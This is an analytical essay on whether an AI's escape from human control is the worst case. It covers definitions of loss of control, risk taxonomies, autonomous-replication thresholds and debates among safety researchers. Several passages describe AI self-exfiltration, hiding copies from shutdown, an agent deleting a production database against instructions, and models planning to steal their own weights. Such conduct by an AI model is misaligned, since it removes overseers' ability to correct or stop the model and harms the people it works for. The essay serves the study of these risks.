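# Is AI escape from human control the worst case?

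## What do "escape", "loss of control" and "worst case" mean?

An AI escape occurs when an AI system gets outside a boundary that its operators set. Many writers on catastrophic AI risk treat escape as the worst thing that could happen. Others treat it as one possible event in a longer sequence, where it could happen before the main harm, after that harm has begun, or not at all.

This disagreement is partly about facts and partly about words. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, found researchers using "loss of control" to mean a powerful AI suddenly breaking out of its developer's laboratory, society slowly coming to depend on AI until people no longer steer it, and failures in systems already on the market. Someone thinking of a sudden breakout and someone thinking of slow dependence will disagree about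 whether escape is the worst case, and they may not notice that they are answering different questions.

### Which boundary?

The systems at issue are mostly agents, which are AI models that run programs, browse the web and use other software to carry out a task over many steps. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and it runs wherever someone has loaded them onto suitable hardware. From there, it can act on other systems through its network connection. Most confusion about escape comes from mixing up where a model runs with where it can act.

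The innermost boundary is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which a developer tests a model or lets it act. An agent that gets out of its sandbox has reached something its operators meant to keep from it, such as another machine in the same company. Its weights have not moved, and a developer who notices can switch the model off.

The next boundary out is the edge of the company's network. An agent that crosses it is acting on other people's computers without their consent. The weights are still on the developer's servers and the developer can still shut the agent down, but any program the agent has started elsewhere may keep running.

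The outermost boundary is the developer's hardware. A model that copies its own weights onto machines outside the developer's control has exfiltrated itself, and the developer can no longer shut that copy down. Autonomous replication is a further step, in which an AI obtains money and computing power and uses them to keep copies of itself running without human help. Self-exfiltration does not guarantee autonomous replication, because somebody has to pay for the servers.

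An agent doesn't have to cross these boundaries in order. An agent that needs internet access for its job starts out connected to the outside world, and a thief can steal the weights from the developer's hardware without the model doing anything.

All three differ from the broader idea of a departure from human control, in which no human can reliably direct, correct or stop the system, wherever it runs. An agent that leaves its sandbox and is shut down an hour later has escaped, but it has not departed from human control. A model on its developer's own servers that nobody dares to switch off, because a power grid depends on it, has departed from human control without escaping. The same is true of a rogue deployment, a model that runs in the developer's data centre without the developer's safety measures, if nobody can find it or stop it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further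 and argues that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, given enough disruption.

### Loss of control in policy documents

The usual policy term is loss of control, and its definitions differ on whether people can get control back.

The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, a set of commitments for developers under the EU AI Act, has a broad definition. Barrett and colleagues quote it in full: the risks come from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and they may arise from deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals and several other sources. Nothing in that wording requires the loss to last. Nothing in it requires an escape either, since self-replication is only one item on the list. (Self-exfiltration of weights turns up elsewhere in the Code, among the serious cybersecurity breaches that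 developers must report, in the text at *AI Act Documents*.)

The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, defined loss of control more strictly, as one or more AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control".

A 2025 incident shows how much these differ. A coding agent deleted an entire production database, the live data behind a working service, despite explicit instructions to change nothing. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, applies both definitions to the incident. Read literally, the Code's definition covers the deletion because humans had failed to direct the agent reliably. The Safety Report's definition does not cover it because regaining control was simple. The study describes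 no escape of any kind, since the agent evidently already had access to the database.

Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code's drafters meant to include such cases, for two reasons. First, the scenarios they found in the research literature are all far larger. Second, the Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The loss of one database could hardly have such an impact. The second reason is stronger because it rests on the Code's own text.

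The Safety Report's wording has since changed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts a situation as loss of control only if regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Stix and colleagues had pointed out that the older phrase, "no clear path", didn't settle whether a situation counted if recovery was possible but ruinously difficult. Under the 2026 wording it does. If people could stop an AI only by shutting down a country's electricity supply, that would now be loss of control even if everybody agreed that the shutdown would work. The database deletion still doesn't count. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, still uses the older phrase, so both versions are current.

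The two documents also differ on whether loss of control includes humans passively ceding it. The Singapore Consensus includes such scenarios, but the Safety Report's section covers only active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, and leaves over-reliance on AI largely to another chapter. A reader who takes that section to cover the whole subject will think loss of control always involves an AI acting to get free.

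*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control from the developer's side. It looks at AI agents that write code and run infrastructure inside an AI company. By this definition, control is lost when people can no longer constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes those agents make there soon enough to prevent serious harm. Here too, this can happen without the agent leaving the systems where the company deployed it.

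In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) set the threshold lower still. They say developers lose control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. They narrow their study to AI that seeks power and resists correction, and judge from 19 experimental studies that loss of control is "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability, and the evidence comes from systems available up to mid-2025.

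In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts the Safety Report's 2026 definition and separates the two cases it covers. Where regaining control is extremely costly, governments need plans for containing the AI and removing the threat. Where it is impossible, only prevention helps. He adds in a footnote that even the impossible cases will vary in severity and will not always lead to extinction or catastrophe, though nobody can undo them. A loss of control can therefore be permanent without being the worst outcome, so any comparison of outcomes has to consider permanence and severity separately.

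### Severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues built a taxonomy on those two properties. Severity is how many people an event harms and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the harm, which includes stopping both the AI and any process it has set off.

They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, looking for passages that explained in some causal detail how an AI could bring about a bad outcome. They kept the 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control, taken from the EU Code, the 2025 Safety Report, the original Singapore Consensus and a US Senate bill. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic cost, which they used as a stand-in for harm. They found suitable estimates for six of these in existing literature and made rough calculations for the other six. Of the 12 scenarios, four end in human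 extinction, two are engineered pandemics, two are disruptions of critical infrastructure, and the remaining four are a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of human manipulation.

The costs run from $30 billion to $550 trillion, far too wide a range for an ordinary axis. Stix and colleagues therefore used a logarithmic one, on which $1 scores 0 and $550 trillion scores 100:

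score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A loss of $1.4 billion scores about 62, since the logarithm of 1.4 × 10⁹ is about 9.15, the logarithm of 5.5 × 10¹⁴ is about 14.74, and 100 × 9.15 / 14.74 is about 62. The cheapest scenario in the set, at $30 billion, scores about 71. Because the scale is logarithmic, a difference of ten points represents a roughly thirtyfold difference in cost, and the 38 points between 62 and 100 represent a factor of nearly 400,000.

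The taxonomy's lower boundary is $1.4 billion in economic losses. In a 2011 risk assessment, the US Department of Homeland Security and its partners treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses, and Stix and colleagues adjusted that sum for inflation. Events below the boundary, such as the database deletion, are *deviation*. They cause some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain them fairly easily. Above the boundary, *bounded loss of control* covers events where the damage is great and containment is difficult but possible, perhaps at great cost. *Strict loss of control* is the most extreme category, where the harm is total and permanent, as in human extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded and four are strict.

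The scenarios give little information about how long the harm would last, so Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for persistence as for severity. Every point on the graph therefore lies on the diagonal. The graph cannot show severe but brief harm, or minor harm that can never be eliminated, such as an escaped model that keeps copying itself from server to server while doing little damage. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that severity and persistence are not always equivalent, but think they nearly are for these 12 cases. The categories are also already being described inconsistently. Uuk and colleagues summarise the bounded category as high in severity and low in persistence, whereas Stix and colleagues describe it as hard to contain.

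The lower boundary is also open to doubt. Stix and colleagues found no small scenarios and infer that researchers do not mean small events when they write about loss of control. But they had selected works on the implications of future AI progress, and people who write about that tend to write about disasters. They concede that extinction may be over-represented because it is easy to put a price on. They also left out the gradual disempowerment of humanity because its outcome was too uncertain. The three categories remain a useful vocabulary, but the counts cover only scenarios that people have written down in detail, and Stix and colleagues do not estimate how likely any of them is.

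### Hazards and losses

An escape is hard to place on such a graph because it is not yet an outcome. Safety engineers distinguish losses from hazards. In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that came to AI from safety-critical industries, analysts first list losses, the real-world results they want to prevent. For AI, Barrett and colleagues give extinction, economic collapse and authoritarian control as examples. The analysts then list hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to those losses. Carlucci and colleagues define a hazard slightly more strongly, as a state that, "when combined with worst-case environmental conditions, will lead to losses".

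One of the hazards on their own list is that a company's safeguards do not match the capabilities of the model it is running. This mismatch makes losses possible, but it need not leave anyone worse off. The company may discover and fix it, or the model may happen to be well behaved.

Barrett and colleagues report that most researchers treat loss of control as a hazard rather than a loss in this sense, because the harm lies in its possible consequences. They contrast this with Francesca Gomez's view that losing control over an AI is itself a psychological harm, which people should prevent whatever else follows. If Gomez is right, every departure from human control does some damage, but it does not follow that the damage is large, let alone the largest possible.

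Carlucci and colleagues distinguish losses to an AI developer from losses to society. A developer can lose proprietary information or human control over its code and infrastructure, while society can suffer deaths or lose human control over critical infrastructure. When a model's weights leak, the company has already suffered its loss, but for everyone else the leak may mean uncontrolled proliferation, with consequences still to come.

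An escape across the developer's hardware boundary can thus be a loss to the company and a hazard to the rest of the world. The dispute over worst cases is about the rest of the world, so escape counts as a hazard here. Someone who thinks escape is the worst case could reply that some hazards lead to losses so reliably that the distinction doesn't matter. A man who has stepped off a cliff, for example, is strictly speaking only in a hazardous state. Whether an AI's escape leads to losses that reliably is an empirical question that definitions can't settle.

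### What "worst case" can mean

"Worst case" has at least three senses. It can mean the most severe possible outcome. It can also mean an upper bound. When computer scientists give a program's worst-case running time, they guarantee that no input of a given size will make it take longer, so a single exception would prove them wrong. Finally, it can mean the case that people plan for. Engineers design a sea wall to hold back a flood of a chosen height, knowing that a higher flood is possible and that the wall would not stop it. The "worst-case environmental conditions" in STPA are also a planning assumption, since the analyst supposes that the surroundings will give no help.

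Gruetzemacher's split shows how much the planning sense of "worst case" can differ from the others. His response plans cover the extremely costly cases but not the impossible ones, because once those happen there is nothing left to respond with. The worst case in his plans is therefore not the worst outcome in his taxonomy. For the impossible cases, he wants governments to spend on making them merely costly instead.

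A company's security team may therefore reasonably treat the theft or self-exfiltration of weights as its worst case, because it is hard to reverse and preventing it is the team's job. The team can do this without having a view on whether humanity has more to fear from something else. The planning assumption becomes misleading when people repeat it as a finding about severity.

### The claims in dispute

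The *ceiling view* holds that escape marks the upper limit of harm. It combines two claims. The *limit claim* is that harm stays below catastrophe as long as no AI has escaped. The *maximum claim* is that escape is the "worst case", meaning that no outcome is more severe.

The limit claim and the maximum claim could each be true without the other. If no AI can cause a catastrophe from inside its developer's data centre, but most escapes would do little harm, the limit claim holds and the maximum claim fails. If an AI that hasn't escaped could help somebody start a pandemic, but an escape would be even worse, the maximum claim holds and the limit claim fails. One credible route to catastrophe without an escape would refute the limit claim, while refuting the maximum claim takes an outcome worse than an escape. A fair test of the maximum claim has to count what follows from the escape as part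 of it, since nobody who holds that claim can mean that copying a file is worse than extinction.

Both claims also depend on which boundary "escape" refers to, and a boundary that makes one claim easier to defend makes the other harder. If escape means leaving the sandbox, the limit claim is fairly modest, because it only requires AI systems to be safe while they stay in their sandboxes. But the maximum claim is then very hard to believe, since a developer can end many such escapes by switching off the model. If escape means leaving the developer's hardware, the maximum claim is more plausible, but the limit claim is much bolder, because it must hold even when an agent is acting freely on other people's computers while its weights remain on the developer's hardware. An argument for the ceiling view has to use the same boundary for both claims.

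The *step view* is that escape is one possible event in a sequence. It may come before the main harm, after it, or not at all. People who hold this view can agree that escape is very dangerous, and that it makes harm more persistent because people can no longer switch the AI off. But they deny that escape by itself determines how bad things get. They can also point to misuse, in which people do harm with an AI that does what they ask, so there may be no disobedient system to contain.

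Replacing "escape" with "loss of control" does not solve these problems. Gruetzemacher chose the Safety Report's 2026 definition of loss of control because, as he reads it, it covers only scenarios that pose catastrophic or existential risk. Saying that loss of control is catastrophic then only repeats the definition. The claim about escape still needs an argument that getting past a particular boundary leads to loss of control in this sense.

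## Why do some researchers treat escape as the worst case?

The view that escape is the worst case is easiest to defend when "escape" means that a model has copied its own weights off its developer's hardware, so the developer can no longer shut it down. Several researchers have argued that this outermost boundary matters far more than the others. But most of them defend only one part of the worst-case view, and some reject the rest.

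### An escape probably can't be undone

Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's research on aligning superhuman AI, made the basic argument in 2023. His rule of thumb is that you control a model if it is running on your servers. If it is running on someone else's, you have to ask their administrator to stop it, who may refuse or not reply. Meanwhile, the model or a thief can make more copies and backups. Leike thinks these are so easy to make and so hard to track down that an exfiltration is probably impossible to reverse.

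The clean-up fails if it misses even one copy of the model. Suppose investigators have a 99% chance of finding any given copy, and each search is independent. For 100 copies, the chance of finding them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 500 copies, it is under 1%. Real searches wouldn't be independent, since one seized server may lead police to the next, but every extra copy still makes the job harder.

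A stored copy does nothing until somebody runs it, and Leike didn't expect a running copy to take over the world. He thought it would most likely fall behind, because building better models takes world-class skill and a great many specialised processors (GPUs). Its abilities would become outdated and its influence would shrink. It might find a niche where it could earn enough to pay its cloud computing bills, perhaps through crime. Criminals might steal it, or it might try to sabotage the policing of rogue AI. Leike judged that this would "not necessarily be catastrophic", though it could do enough damage that developers had to prevent it.

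Part of his argument concerns severity. Tighter security makes it harder for a model to escape, so the models that still manage it will be more capable and do more harm. If that is right, escapes should become rarer and worse as security improves. But this reasoning only compares escapes with each other and doesn't show that the worst of them would be a catastrophe.

In Stix and colleagues' terms, irreversibility makes an escape persistent but not necessarily severe, and the maximum claim requires both. Irreversibility does not support the limit claim, because the difficulty of recapturing an escaped model has no bearing on what happens before any AI escapes.

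### Mistakes can be corrected only while the switch works

Persistence still matters for severity, because harm adds up. If an agent does damage at a steady rate and its operators switch it off when they notice, then

total harm = harm per day × days until shutdown

An agent that costs its victims $1 million a day costs them $3 million if it runs for three days. If it is running where nobody can reach it, the daily cost is no higher, but nobody can say when the total will stop growing.

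Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of extinction from AI, make a much larger version of the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Adler's review, they think people could learn by trial and error to make an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, as they did with flight, where some pioneers died and others learned from it. But they argue that with a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms people across the board, the first serious error may leave no chance to try again, which Adler calls "one-strike-and-you're-out".

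Some legislators also see the off switch as a main defence. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, two members of the US Congress, have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, the Act would require AI companies to be able to turn off their systems quickly, including in a loss of control scenario. But a company can only turn off a model running on hardware it can reach.

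The correction argument gives the limit claim some support. If operators can end every mistake early, no single mistake should grow very large. But this works only if the daily harm is modest and operators shut the AI down promptly. If an AI did most of its damage in one act, before anyone noticed, shutting it down would prevent little of the harm.

The shutdown may not be prompt either. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that companies are reluctant to turn off a source of revenue. They say that companies that saw AIs planning to steal their own weights found reasons to dismiss each incident, such as that the AI was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was contrived. Those excuses may sometimes have been correct. Still, if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the pattern, many days could pass before shutdown even if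 the model never escapes.

The correction argument also does not show that escape is the worst case, because harm with no known end can still be limited. An escaped model that funded itself through petty fraud for 30 years might do less total damage than a short war.

### Autonomous replication as a danger threshold

Nobody can safely test whether an AI would cause a catastrophe, so researchers looked for an earlier step that they could test. A team at ARC Evals, now called METR, proposed autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) defines ARA as the ability to acquire resources, make copies of oneself and adapt to new challenges "in the wild". The team built four simple agents and gave them 12 relevant tasks, but the agents finished only the easiest ones. The team still warned that its tests couldn't rule out ARA in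 the next generation of models, meaning models with something like a hundred times more effective computing power, unless developers also tested those models partway through training.

That work showed that the agents of 2023 were well short of dangerous. Later that year, one of the researchers, Hjalmar Wijk, tried to identify the point at which agents would become dangerous. He presented the result as a rough personal attempt, not an official standard.

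Wijk's test starts after an escape. The AI is in an unmonitored data centre with internet access, a machine for running programs, some money, and a copy of its own weights and supporting code. It meets the threshold if it can pay for and set up replicas, and become plausibly resilient to people trying to stop it. To do that, it must earn more than it spends, buy computing power, install itself on new machines and handle failures. Each replica should end up with roughly the resources the original started with, so it can repeat the process.

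Wijk made four assumptions so that evaluators could check this in a laboratory, and all four lower the bar:

- If the AI can go from one copy to a few, evaluators assume it could go on to many.
- Its resilience need only be plausible. It should be able either to hide its tracks or to get computing power in several different ways. Wijk was not confident that either would really be enough.
- The world may change only in ordinary ways, such as a website closing or a bank tightening its checks. He had in mind about a year's worth of change, and nothing that would cost society anywhere near $1 billion.
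- Where a realistic test would be illegal or unsafe, evaluators assume that circumstances favour the AI.

He then sketched two lists of tasks. Almost any AI capable of ARA should manage everything on the easier list, which includes opening an email account and a cloud computing account, creating a Bitcoin wallet, and finding the addresses of two people who recently joined a given company. Failing these tasks would be good evidence that an AI couldn't replicate, though passing them all wouldn't prove that it could. The harder list has borderline tasks, such as obtaining a simulated student's university password with a fraudulent email, or building a booking website for a client offering about $2,000. Wijk suggested that a developer could promise to train no model that could pass, say, half of a set of tasks at this level.

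A threshold this far below catastrophe is useful because the later stages are hard to estimate. Wijk thought it would be very difficult to put any bound on the risk from an AI that was improving itself beyond human control. Such an AI might earn billions from cybercrime, or make itself better at designing biological weapons. Evaluators can more easily check whether the AI could keep itself running at all. If it can't, they can rule out most of those possibilities. Otherwise they look more closely, and a false alarm means some extra work.

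Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, defended the idea in this way in 2024. He agreed with Richard Ngo, a critic who was then a researcher at OpenAI, that ARA wasn't very compelling as a threat in its own right, but called it a reasonable threshold to use "to (somewhat) bound danger". Ngo accepted that ruling out ARA rules out most danger, because ARA requires so little capability. He thought most people could do the sort of tasks involved in buying computing power. Greenblatt thought it would take a decent software engineer, and Ngo conceded that he was probably right.

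This argument supports the limit claim, or part of it. The argument is that an AI that couldn't survive on its own outside probably can't do catastrophic harm on its own either. It doesn't support the maximum claim, because it doesn't show that an AI that could survive outside would do catastrophic harm.

Even the support for the limit claim has two gaps. The claim covers every AI that hasn't escaped, including one that could pass all of Wijk's tasks but is still on its developer's servers, and the threshold gives no reason to think that AI is safe. The second gap came up in a later exchange between Wijk and Greenblatt. Wijk had written that if an AI clearly couldn't manage the cybersecurity needed to avoid being shut down, this was a fairly strong argument that it posed no threat. Greenblatt replied that such an AI might still cause serious problems with the access its own developer had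 given it, though he didn't rate the risk very highly. Wijk agreed that he had put his claim too broadly and had meant only rogue agents operating independently. His narrower claim leaves out AIs working inside the company, which the limit claim has to cover.

### The point of no return

*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024) argues that the same abilities are themselves a main reason to worry. Segerie works at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation. His post adds to Leike's argument by explaining how an escaped AI could multiply and why it might become more dangerous over time.

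Whether the AI can keep multiplying depends on money. Segerie argues that if a GPU costs $1 an hour, an AI that can continuously earn $1 an hour would multiply something like exponentially. An AI that earns exactly $1 only covers its rent, but if every copy earns $1.10, ten copies have a spare dollar an hour, which pays for an eleventh. He expects the number of copies to level off eventually, but by then, he thinks, the AI would be like an endemic virus. Cutting off the internet would starve cities, and even that wouldn't work, because copies could lie dormant on private computers until somebody restarted them.

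Segerie then argues that natural selection would favor copies that avoid deletion, so over time the surviving AIs should become more capable and better at preserving themselves, and their goals should shift toward self-preservation. Eventually they would compete with people for energy and space. He put the chance of an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control at 60% if an AI could replicate, hide and resist shutdown.

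This is closer to the ceiling view than anything Leike or Wijk argued, because here the harm grows. Yet the post puts escape near the start of the sequence. Segerie didn't expect the first such AIs to kill everyone, and thought early versions might be dumb enough for people to stop. He wrote that loss of control "arrives way before death". When commenters pressed him, he said one outcome was being stuck forever with something like ChaosGPT, a crude 2023 agent told to destroy humanity. He said people would die, but it would not be an existential threat. So his point of no return is the point after which recovery is unlikely, and the worst may come much later.

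The natural selection part of the case is the weakest. *The Selfish Machine* sets out the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, some variants must do better than others, and offspring must inherit the differences. It also reports Dan Hendrycks's argument that advanced AI will meet these conditions in a competitive economy. An escaped model easily meets the inheritance condition, because a copied file is identical to the original. But identical copies don't vary, so selection can't begin until the copies alter themselves or someone alters them.

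Ngo called the argument fairly weak. Segerie agreed that evolution is very slow compared with deliberate design, and said he expected the main push to come from open-source developers, who would make such agents cheaper and easier to run because it was profitable. That mechanism is more plausible, but it has little to do with escape, since developers who publish a model's weights can no longer recall it. Hendrycks's competitive economy doesn't require an escape either, because companies choose which systems to keep and which to drop.

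Ngo's main objection was that an escaped AI would have relatively little power. It would have to evade everyone trying to shut it down while improving as fast as the leading laboratories, with a small fraction of their computing power. If it grew large enough to spend large sums of money, it would also have to fool the police. Meanwhile, people would be deliberately deploying millions of other AIs, some perhaps with bad goals, and giving them sensitive work such as developing the next generation of AI. Ngo found those AIs much more worrying. He compared the fear of escaped AIs to worrying about North Korea's weapons programme while the United States and China raced to build something far more destructive than nuclear weapons.

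Others in the discussion disputed parts of this argument. An AI good at hacking might not need to keep up with the laboratories' research, because it could steal the results. One commenter added that, on Ngo's account, escaped AIs become irrelevant only if the laboratories destroy the world first, which is not reassuring. That's a fair point about the danger of escape, but escape still isn't the worst case if AIs that people have deployed on purpose could do even more harm.

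The replies left one serious argument for treating escape as special, which is that escaped AIs won't be party to any agreement to slow AI development. Ngo expected that a world able to coordinate a big slowdown could also throttle escaped AIs. Greenblatt replied that this would reduce the risk without eliminating it, and guessed that powerful AIs at large might make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work. Wijk doubted that anyone could shut all of them down, since they could split into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, much as insurgent groups do. But he said that he wasn't predicting a takeover, and that the skills needed to survive would not be enough for one. On this view, an escape removes the option of a slowdown, and how much that matters depends on how badly people turn out to need one.

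Ngo also thought that the field had confused a measuring tool with a prediction. He said researchers introduced ARA mainly because it was concrete, easy to measure and roughly correlated with other dangers, and people then began treating it as the danger itself. He reported that "Paul", presumably Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation that ARC Evals grew out of, regretted this. The shift shows in the literature: the original ARC Evals report calls ARA a cluster of capabilities, while *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) calls it a threat model, in which replication is an essential step towards a fleet of AIs going out of control. A similar confusion may partly explain the appeal of the ceiling view. If researchers test for danger by asking whether an AI could survive an escape, other people may conclude that escape is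 the danger.

### An AI that nobody could beat

Ngo made one large exception, for superintelligences. He agreed that they could do everything an escaped AI would need to do, and that their replicating freely would be "pretty terrible". The arguments so far have not assumed an AI this capable, but they need to, because an escape that nobody can undo is the worst possible outcome only if the AI can defeat everyone who opposes it.

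According to *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a critical review in The Argument, the first explicit premise of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to. Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that someone who had an AI as far above us as we are above ants would probably have a decisive advantage over every other actor in the world.

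Bengio's 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise* suggests how copying itself might help an AI reach such a level. A program that can spread to many computers can pool what its copies learn, and so improve faster than any person could. Escape could therefore make an AI more capable. However, a developer that runs a million copies in its own data centres gets the same benefit, probably with much better hardware. Bengio also wrote that the severity of the harm from an AI with the wrong goals "remains unknown" and would depend on the details.

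If we grant the premise, and also assume that the AI has goals incompatible with human survival, the claim that escape is the worst case becomes quite strong. An escape would then lead to extinction, and only someone who thinks that some fates are worse than extinction could name a worse outcome. But the claim then rests mostly on the AI's power and goals, not on the escape itself. Soares more or less says so himself. He told Clearer Thinking that the misbehaviour of AIs at the time, which included trying to escape, could be "kind of cute", while building a superhuman AI with anything like current methods would be a death sentence. The attempt to escape is much the same in both cases, but the AI attempting it is different.

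The premise is also contested. A review in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven and lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares don't settle, including whether a hostile AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The ant comparison can't settle that question because it assumes the size of the gap, which critics dispute. It is hard to see what evidence could settle it, short of building such an AI. This uncertainty is a reason to take the premise seriously as a risk, but not to treat it as established.

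The same premise also weakens the limit claim, which is a bigger problem for the ceiling view. An AI powerful enough to defeat all of humanity after escaping could presumably do a great deal before escaping, by persuading the people around it or using whatever internet connection it has been given. Yudkowsky and Soares think so. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website says that being on a computer connected to the internet "isn't much of a limitation" on how a purely digital AI could affect us.

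A defender of the ceiling view could reply that such an AI would always escape first, because escaping would be useful to it. No catastrophe would then happen without an escape, so the limit claim would be true. But according to the website, a smart AI also escapes before anyone knows there is an issue. If so, operators who had seen no escape couldn't conclude that they were safe, and supporting that conclusion would be the main practical use of the limit claim.

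Yudkowsky and Soares provide the premise that the ceiling view needs, but they don't hold that view. They don't expect developers to keep a superintelligence confined, and they don't think confinement would offer much protection even if developers did. They think the decisive mistake is building it, as the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes clear.

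## What must happen between an escape and a catastrophe?

In the simplest form of the step view, the escape comes first and any catastrophe comes later. Buck Shlegeris distinguishes two kinds of catastrophe in Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* (2024). A *terminal catastrophe* is the outcome people want to avoid, such as an AI amassing power, starting a war or launching nuclear weapons. An *instrumental catastrophe* is an event that makes people lose control of the situation, so that a terminal catastrophe becomes likely and much harder to prevent. His central example of an instrumental catastrophe is a rogue deployment, such as a model that has copied itself to outside servers.

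Shlegeris sometimes calls an AI's escape from a data centre a catastrophe, but in this essay he reserves the word for the end result. He thinks that starting a rogue deployment may be easy but that causing a catastrophe takes a lot of work. An AI seeking global power would have to build up wealth, weapons or mass influence. Humans find all of these very hard, so an AI that wasn't far more intelligent than humans would need a great many actions to succeed.

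By this definition, an escape is an instrumental catastrophe only if it makes a terminal catastrophe likely. Whether an escape qualifies therefore depends on how likely the AI is to get through every step between the two.

### What an escaped AI still needs

A model that has copied its weights onto a machine outside its developer's control first needs hardware that can run it, and most computers can't. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3.5-122B, a mid-sized model that anyone can download. Its weights take up about 119 gigabytes, and it runs on two high-end GPUs that together cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent. The most capable models may need far more hardware. If an escaped model can't find a suitable machine, or loses the only one it has, it can't run.

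Next, somebody has to pay for the hardware, unless the AI steals it. To rent hardware, the AI has to earn a steady income and get past the provider's identity checks. If it steals the hardware instead, it has to avoid the owner's attention. Owners of expensive GPUs have good reason to notice unauthorized use, because they could be renting the GPUs out. They are less likely to notice the theft of an old office computer, but one of those can't run a strong model.

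The AI also has to survive attempts to shut it down. A provider can close its account, and an owner can wipe the machine it runs on. Extra copies protect it against this, but making them involves large file transfers and unusual GPU use, which defenders can look for. Air and colleagues think detection would still be difficult, because ordinary AI work looks much the same. In their tests, making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes. They cite a 2024 estimate that the typical company takes ten days to detect an intruder.

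Surviving for years is harder for an escaped AI than surviving for a month, because software companies fix the flaws it has been exploiting, banks change their checks, and laboratories release better models. Making identical copies of itself doesn't solve this, so the AI has to improve its tools or retrain itself, and serious retraining takes much more computing power than running the model does.

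Finally, the AI needs enough of an advantage over everyone opposing it to cause a catastrophe. Its opponents will include companies and governments with AI of their own, probably running on much better hardware. The AI also needs a way to do physical harm on a huge scale. According to Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, people who warn of a sudden loss of control typically don't explain how it would physically lead to an existential catastrophe. They argue instead that catastrophe is the default outcome once somebody builds a superintelligence. To fill the gap, Chin borrows a fictional scenario in which a superintelligent AI creates bioweapons, builds drones and drives humanity extinct.

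The vagueness doesn't show that the last step is impossible. But like the comparison with ants, the argument takes the AI's superiority for granted.

### How the steps combine

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the later steps. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI escapes from its developer's hardware. If it escapes, it has a 50% chance of surviving. If it survives, it has a 20% chance of gaining large resources, and if it gains them, there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe by way of an escape is then

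0.10 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.001

Suppose also that if no AI escapes, there is a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe by some other route. Since there is a 90% chance of no escape, this adds

0.9 × 0.002 = 0.0018

The total risk is 0.0028, and escape accounts for about 36% of it. If the chance of the last step rises from 10% to 50% and everything else stays the same, the risk from escape becomes 0.005, the total becomes 0.0068, and escape's share rises to about 74%. The two routes are equally risky when the chance of the last step is 18%. People who agree about how likely an AI is to escape can therefore still disagree about whether escape is the main danger.

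With the original numbers, it is also hard to say which route is "worse". The chance of a catastrophe is 1% if an AI escapes and 0.2% if none does. An escape therefore makes a catastrophe five times more likely, but most of the total risk comes from cases without an escape, because they are nine times as common. Preventing every escape would reduce the total risk only from 0.28% to 0.2%, since a catastrophe could still happen without one. Because a 1% chance of catastrophe isn't "likely", the escape in this example wouldn't be an instrumental catastrophe in Shlegeris's sense.

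Multiplying separate guesses for each step is a well-known mistake when the steps share a cause, and here it makes escape look safer than it is, because all the later steps depend on how capable the AI is. Suppose the AI is equally likely to be weak, with a 10% chance of completing each of the three steps after the escape, or strong, with a 90% chance. The average chance at each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 12.5%. But the weak AI completes all three steps 0.1% of the time and the strong one 72.9% of the time, so the correct answer is the average of those figures, 36.5%, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the AI is strong.

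### What replication tests have found

The best evidence concerns whether an AI can copy itself onto new machines, because researchers can test that in a laboratory. But Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for autonomous replication as only "speculative". They found two studies that met their criteria. Three of the reviewers scored each study on whether it measured the right ability, whether it covered all of that ability, and whether the results would carry over to the real world. Both studies did reasonably well on the first question and less well on the other two. However, Pan and colleagues' study supported the claim that AI can replicate autonomously, and Black and colleagues' study counted against it. Under the review's rules, such a tie produces the rating "speculative".

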